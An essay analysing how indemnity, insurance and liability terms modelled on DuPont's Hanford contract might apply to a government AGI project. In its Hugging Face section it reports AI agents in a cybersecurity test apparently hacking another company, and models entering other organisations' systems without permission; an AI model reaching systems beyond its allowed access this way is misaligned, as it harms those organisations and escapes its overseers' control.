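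In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI companies might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and "voluntarily" merge their efforts. Congress would provide trillions of dollars. The government would keep the military uses, and the companies would be free to develop civilian ones once the initial danger had passed. The essay leaves the details as "a story for another day" and proposes no fee or liability terms.

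*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the government puts all AGI development into one project under its direct control. It suggests that the President could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to control the supply of computing power, which might in practice stop them from training advanced models outside the project. The companies would still be private, so without a written indemnity they would be in much the same position as Hercules when it made Agent Orange.

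The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by an order signed on 24 November 2025, differs from a national AGI project. It aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years by giving scientists better AI tools, according to ServerNews' *США объявил о заключении партнёрских отношений с 24 ведущими IT-компаниями*, a Russian trade report that draws on Bloomberg. Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed memoranda of understanding with the department. Google, for example, offered the department's 17 national laboratories accelerated access to its scientific models.

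A company making an offer like Google's supplies tools it has already built, whereas DuPont built a new plant for the government to own. Memoranda of understanding usually leave prices and liabilities to later contracts, and the terms of any such contracts are unconfirmed. The Price-Anderson indemnity for the department's laboratory contractors covers only nuclear accidents, so it would not protect them in an AI accident.

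Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise about safety, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers covers who pays for harm. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as light regulation, which the President called "self-policing".

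Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. They aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date.

Neither the Genesis Mission nor the accord is the programme the commission asked for. No AI company is confirmed to have sought or received an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, the 1958 law that grew out of the wartime authority for DuPont's contract. The public might not hear of such an indemnity, because the yearly reports to Congress on the law's use have stopped.

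### The authority already available

An AGI project could offer its contractors some protection under existing law. In 1988 the Administrative Conference of the United States listed separate indemnity laws for military research, health research and nuclear contractors, as well as Public Law 85-804. If the Defense Department ran the project, the military research law would probably be the first option.

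The department's contracting rules, DFARS, set out how that law works. Under the clause *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, the government may cover outsiders' claims for death, injury and property damage, and damage to the contractor's own property. The contract must define the risk as "unusually hazardous", the loss must arise from the direct performance of the contract, and insurance must not already cover it. *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work* adds that Public Law 85-804 applies only to work that the research law does not cover.

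Much would depend on the words "direct performance." A loss would probably qualify if a model damaged a power grid while the contractor was testing it for the government, but probably not if the company later sold a version of the same model to a bank and it emptied customers' accounts. If spies stole the model during the contract and used it to attack a hospital a year later, lawyers could dispute coverage at length. DuPont's indemnity, which covered any loss connected with the work, would have avoided much of this dispute.

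### DuPont's position and an AI developer's

DuPont had only one possible customer for plutonium, but an AI developer would sell the government much the same system it sells to businesses and the public, and would presumably want to keep those customers. A broad indemnity could then unintentionally protect its commercial business. If a flaw in a shared model harmed both a government office and a private hospital, the company would have a strong incentive to attribute the flaw to its government work.

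DuPont and today's AI companies differ just as much in expertise. DuPont relied on others for the physics, and its contract disclaimed responsibility for the data they supplied. AI companies design the models, run the experiments and generally know more about the dangers than officials do. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that developers can usually prevent harm from advanced AI more cheaply than anyone else, so the law should hold them responsible for it. On that view, an AI developer's contract should not include DuPont's disclaimer.

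Broad indemnity might still suit other contractors. The commission wanted to include cloud and data-centre companies, which could end up running a secret model they had not designed and could not inspect. Such a company is much more like DuPont than the model's developer is, or even like the machine shops that cut uranium without knowing what it was. The same project could sensibly give its builders and suppliers broad protection and the model's developer less.

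Insurance is a closer call. Nobody could price an accident at Hanford, so DuPont's insurer took no risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sets out criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses happen by chance and have an upper bound, and that both sides can accept the premium. A catastrophic AI accident fails at least the upper-bound criterion, but many smaller accidents meet it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies while specialists and start-ups try to fill the gap.

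An AI developer can therefore buy at least some real insurance, which DuPont could not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the upper limit of what commercial insurers could cover at about $20 billion. That is a rough figure for a new market, but it suggests that an indemnity should begin well above the first dollar of loss.

Secrecy could again make it hard for contractors to get insurance. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and Aschenbrenner wants the core researchers to work under constant monitoring in secure facilities. If the project kept insurers out to protect its secrets, as the Army did, they could not inspect the work or judge the risk, and the government would be partly responsible for the developer being uninsurable.

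DuPont also gave up any claim on the product. An AI developer would already have valuable models, and the project would probably build on them. Even if the government owned the new model outright, the company's researchers would remember how they had made it.

Finally, DuPont wanted to leave the project, so it had little to gain by pleasing the Army. AI developers intend AGI to be their main business. That gives them a commercial reputation to protect, which should make them more careful, but it also gives them a reason to use a government contract to get ahead of competitors.

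### What a dollar would mean

Together, these differences make a one-dollar fee almost meaningless for an AI developer unless the contract also limits how the company can use the results.

Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year from selling its models. It agrees to work on the national project for one dollar, the government pays for all the computers, and the company may use what it learns. If that knowledge raises its revenue by 5 per cent, the company receives an extra $2 billion a year. It could truthfully say it took no profit from the contract, but the contract would have been worth far more to it than any ordinary fee.

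DuPont could answer its critics by accepting a one-dollar fee only because it also gave up its patents and meant to leave the business. If it had opened a chain of private plutonium plants in 1947, critics would have accused it of war profiteering again. An AGI developer that gave up its fee but kept the technology would still be open to a similar accusation.

A one-dollar fee would also leave the government with nothing to withhold for bad practice, whereas the threat of losing $200 million might influence even a very rich company. The government could threaten to cut off computing power instead, but cutting it off would delay its own project.

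A nominal fee would make more sense for a university, a non-profit laboratory, or a company that joined reluctantly and had no use for the results. A national project might well hire some of each.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under DuPont's clause

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was hacked in July 2026. OpenAI concluded in its August 2026 incident report that a swarm of its own AI agents, which it was running in a cybersecurity test, had probably carried out the attack.

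If the test had been part of a government contract with DuPont's terms, and Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for $30 million, the loss would clearly have been connected with the work. So the government would have had to defend the suit, pay the lawyers and pay any judgment directly.

Under Article XXXII, only misconduct by a listed corporate officer could cost the company its protection. The behaviour of the agents would therefore not have affected that protection, and neither would carelessness by the engineer who set up the test. This limit made some sense for a huge wartime workforce, but it makes less sense for agents that the company itself trained and chose to run.

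The result might have been different if an executive had known that the test could reach the open internet and had allowed it anyway. The government would have had to show that the executive held one of the listed titles, that allowing the test was wilful misconduct rather than poor judgment, and that it directly caused the break-in. OpenAI's lawyers could have answered that the direct cause was a decision made by the agents and not by anyone at the company, an argument the drafters of 1943 had no reason to consider.

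Under the current rules for military research, OpenAI might have had no protection. Officials worried about biological weapons might have defined the hazardous risk as biological and left out computer intrusions. A broader definition might not have helped, because the rules cover death, injury and property damage, and courts might not treat copied data or lost customers as property damage.

DuPont's wording covers surprises much better, as the Morgantown case showed. But a company with such broad cover has little reason to tell the government which accidents it expects. Having to list the dangers in advance at least makes both sides think about them.

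The example also suggests that an indemnity should not cover everything. Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission, as well as incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed. A large company could pay for a $30 million loss from such an incident itself, or insure against it. If the Treasury paid from the first dollar, as it would have for DuPont, the company would have less reason to fix its test environments.

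### Participation, speed and someone able to pay

The wartime argument for indemnity was that DuPont would not have taken the job without it. This argument is weaker for companies that are already spending their own money to build AGI, and the government could also compel them to take part under the Defense Production Act. But a company that believed one accident could bankrupt it would have good reason to obey slowly, send lawyers to every meeting and keep its best people on other work.

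Indemnity can also save time. DuPont's letter contract already promised protection, so the company could start work before the lawyers had finished the full contract. An AGI project in a hurry could similarly agree to an indemnity for the first six months while negotiating the permanent one. The danger is that a temporary promise drafted in a week becomes the model for the permanent one.

The best argument for an indemnity is that it would help ensure injured people are compensated. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on nuclear accidents to argue that once claims exceed what private companies can pay, only governments can reliably compensate everyone in full. Suppose an AI accident does $60 billion of harm, and the developer has $10 billion of assets and $20 billion of insurance, the maximum Trout thinks possible. The injured would collect half of what they are owed. With an unlimited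 indemnity they could collect all of it, although Congress might first have to appropriate the money.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* similarly argues for public cover modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, mainly so that victims receive compensation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes that Act as covering a commercial reactor accident in three layers: about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry, and the rest from the government. It credits this structure with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market.

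The third layer is weaker than that description suggests. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Act caps liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Congress has undertaken to consider further help above the cap, but it has not promised to pay. A copy of Price-Anderson would therefore not guarantee full compensation.

The government could also compensate victims without indemnifying anyone, by paying them from a public fund and then suing the company for whatever it could afford. Victims would have the same protection, and the company would have more reason to be careful. The case for indemnifying the company therefore has to rest on the arguments about participation and speed, which are weaker.

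### Would the companies take less care?

An indemnified developer has less to lose from an accident. Cristian Trout, who has written in the most detail about the nuclear precedent for AI, has two replies to this objection.

The first argument is that the largest harms already exceed what a developer could pay. Ordinary liability gives the developer little reason to worry about harm beyond that point, so an indemnity for the excess removes little of its incentive to be careful. This is right about the excess, but an indemnity like DuPont's would also protect the company's own assets, and the risk of losing those does affect its decisions.

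His second reply is that governments rescue important industries and disaster victims whether or not they have promised to. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) treats this as a reason to make the promise openly and charge for it. Under its proposal, developers who train models above a certain size would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run, with higher fees for riskier runs.

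Power companies once paid a fee for their Price-Anderson indemnity based on the size of the reactor. Trout points out that this gave them no reason to take more care after they had chosen the size. A fee for AI indemnity would need to depend on the risk itself, which is hard for officials to estimate when the company has most of the information.

His answer is to survey experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum:

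1. The government asks each expert a question such as how likely a given disaster is if a company trains a model of a certain size.
2. It also asks each expert to predict how the others will answer.
3. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.
4. If most of the others answer honestly, each expert can expect to earn most by being honest too.

A developer would want to understate the danger to keep its fee low. The government could deal with this by ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and by making sure most of the experts are independent. Developers could report how dangerous they think their work is without revealing how it works, which is an advantage for a secret project.

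The scheme depends on experts who know something about the risk. If nobody understands it, the survey will collect only honest guesses. The experts could also collude, for which Trout proposes heavy fines. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He also notes that no government could pay for an existential disaster, so the promise to compensate for one would be worthless, though the fee could still discourage it beforehand.

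A national project raises another difficulty, because a government that repays a contractor's costs might also repay the fee. Suppose the fee for a training run is $100 million, or $60 million if the developer adds a safeguard that costs $20 million. A company spending its own money would save $20 million by adding the safeguard. It would gain nothing if the government repaid both the fee and the safeguard, but would save $40 million if the government repaid only the safeguard. An AGI contract that used Trout's idea would therefore have to state that the fee was not an allowable cost.

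### What the nuclear insurers did

Trout also hopes private insurers would act partly as regulators by inspecting their customers, advising them on safety and charging careless ones more. He would make developers strictly liable for the worst AI accidents, so victims need not prove carelessness, and require developers to insure against those accidents.

The nuclear record gives him some support. According to Trout, a 1981 study used premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers had very little data, but they inspected plants and had their own money at stake.

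The Three Mile Island reactor had liability insurance when it partially melted down in 1979, and Trout accepts that sceptics have a point. He attributes much of the later improvement in safety to an institute that the nuclear companies created to inspect one another, and to their jointly owned insurer, which covered only members of the institute. Since 1975 each company had been liable for a share of the cost of an accident at any company's plant, but it would have to pay only afterwards. He thinks the prospect of paying was too remote to make the companies police each other. On this evidence, an AGI project should collect its contractors' contributions before an accident.

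Trout now works for a company that insures AI, although it did not pay for this research. His conclusion that insurers would make AI safer is plausible, but nuclear power is the most favourable comparison he has. A reactor does much the same thing for decades, while an AI model's owner may replace it a few months after an insurer inspects it.

If an AGI project wanted insurers to improve safety, the insurers would have to risk some of their own money and have access to the work, unlike Travelers at Hanford. Trout would also bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement through an insurer they own alone, because no outsider would then have money at stake.

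### Hidden debt and loyalty to the President

An indemnity is tempting because it costs the government nothing on the day an official signs it. Suppose an indemnified project has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The indemnity then costs an average of $500 million a year, but the government's accounts may show nothing until the year it owes the $500 billion.

Trout's reply about rescues applies here too. If the government would end up paying anyway, a written promise makes an existing debt visible, but only if somebody estimates the debt and publishes the figure, or at least shows it to Congress. The promise to DuPont was in writing, but almost no one could see it.

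The other objection is that indemnities could give officials power over the contractor. DuPont's protection depended on the President's approval, and under Public Law 85-804 the head of an agency now decides contract by contract. A company building AGI might need a new indemnity for each phase of the work. If it faced ruin without one, it would find it hard to refuse an improper request from the officials who could grant it, such as a request to give the President's staff private access to the system.

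The misconduct exception offers little protection against this. An executive who knowingly broke the law on an official's instructions would have committed wilful misconduct, and the company could lose its indemnity. But the government would have to prove the misconduct, and the officials who gave the instructions would decide whether to try.

Aschenbrenner worries about the opposite danger, that a chief executive with a superhuman AI could overthrow the government. He trusts the courts, the constitution and the military chain of command more than the boards of AI companies. This is a serious argument for public control, but public control does not require the executive branch to have discretion over who receives an indemnity. Congress could make the protection automatic for any contractor that met published conditions, as it did for the Energy Department's nuclear contractors in 1988. A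 company could then refuse an improper order without losing protection for work it had already done.

### Drafting the contract

If a national project did decide to offer an indemnity, the drafters could do better than Article XXXII, though each improvement has a price.

A cap on the government's indemnity limits what the public could owe but leaves the company liable for everything above the cap. A cap on the company's liability protects both the company and the government, but victims go uncompensated for any harm above it. With a liability cap of $200 billion, victims of an accident that did $300 billion of harm would recover about two-thirds of their losses. Trout uses $200 billion as an example of the level beyond which a higher cap would probably reduce the amount of AI work without making it safer. He offers no data for the figure, so it would be unwise to write it into a contract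 on that basis.

The contract also needs a lower limit, below which the company or its insurer pays. One model is *Hazardous research projects*, a law in the United States Code on veterans' health research, which indemnifies a contractor only for losses above the financial protection it must carry. An AGI developer might have to cover the first $5 billion of losses, half from insurance and half from its own assets. Small companies could not meet this requirement, so the project would have fewer developers to choose from. Drafters could set a lower amount for suppliers.

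The misconduct exception in FAR's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), the standard clause, covers more people than DuPont's list, including managers who direct a whole plant or a separate major operation. In an AI company, it might cover the head of a data centre but not the person who decides that a model is safe enough to test. The drafters should name that person's job in the exception, along with the job of anyone who can order a training run to stop. They could also extend the exception from wilful misconduct to recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious danger.

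A wider exception to the indemnity gives executives a reason not to learn about problems. If the company loses its indemnity when its president ignores a warning, his staff may stop putting warnings in writing. To address this, the contract could require written safety reports at fixed times and treat a missing report as misconduct, though this would create more paperwork and some false alarms.

An exception should not leave victims unpaid either. The government could pay them first and then try to recover the money from the company. It would sometimes recover very little, and taxpayers would pay the rest.

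**Notice to Congress.** Aschenbrenner notes that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project and thinks an AGI project should not repeat this. The agency could send the relevant committees the exact wording of the indemnity within thirty days, with an estimate of the largest likely loss and the name of the official who approved the terms. The notice could be secret if necessary.

More people would then know the project's secrets, and a rival might infer from a precise definition of the dangers what the developers thought their system could soon do. Notice would also not stop a bad indemnity. Congress could require its own approval for indemnities above a certain amount, but a company might then refuse to start work until Congress voted. A temporary indemnity with a modest cap would reduce that delay.

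The authority to make new promises should also expire unless Congress renews it, as Trout recommends for his own programme. Promises already made would have to continue, since claims may arise decades later.

**A compensation fund** financed in advance would let injured people receive some money without waiting for a lawsuit or a vote in Congress. Unlike the benefit fund for DuPont's workers, it should have public rules, an independent body to decide claims, and no closing date while injuries could still plausibly appear.

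The hardest part would be deciding what counts as an "AI incident", which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns would be disputed. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, and whether the accident involved weapons of mass destruction or hit critical infrastructure. A fund that used only these criteria would exclude many people with smaller losses. A looser definition would attract claims for ordinary software failures and for fraud that happened to involve AI. The money would also sit unused in the meantime, as most of the deposit with Travelers did.

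The strictest limit on private use would be to copy DuPont's terms in full, so that the government owns the model and the company may not sell it or anything derived from it. A one-dollar fee would mean what it meant at Hanford only under these terms. Most leading developers would probably refuse them, and compelling the companies would not stop their researchers from resigning. These terms could also keep useful medical or scientific applications from the public for years.

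A milder contract could let the company use the results after a delay, in return for giving the government a share of the revenue. Aschenbrenner points to Boeing, which built bombers for the government and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. The government would get some of its money back, but officials would have to work out which commercial products came from the project, and the company would have a financial incentive to undercount them.

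Under either version, the indemnity should cover only the company's work for the government. If the company sells a commercial model that uses the project's results, it should insure that model and be liable for it like any other seller. Otherwise taxpayers would cover the risks of a private product, while competitors that had stayed out of the project had to buy their own insurance.
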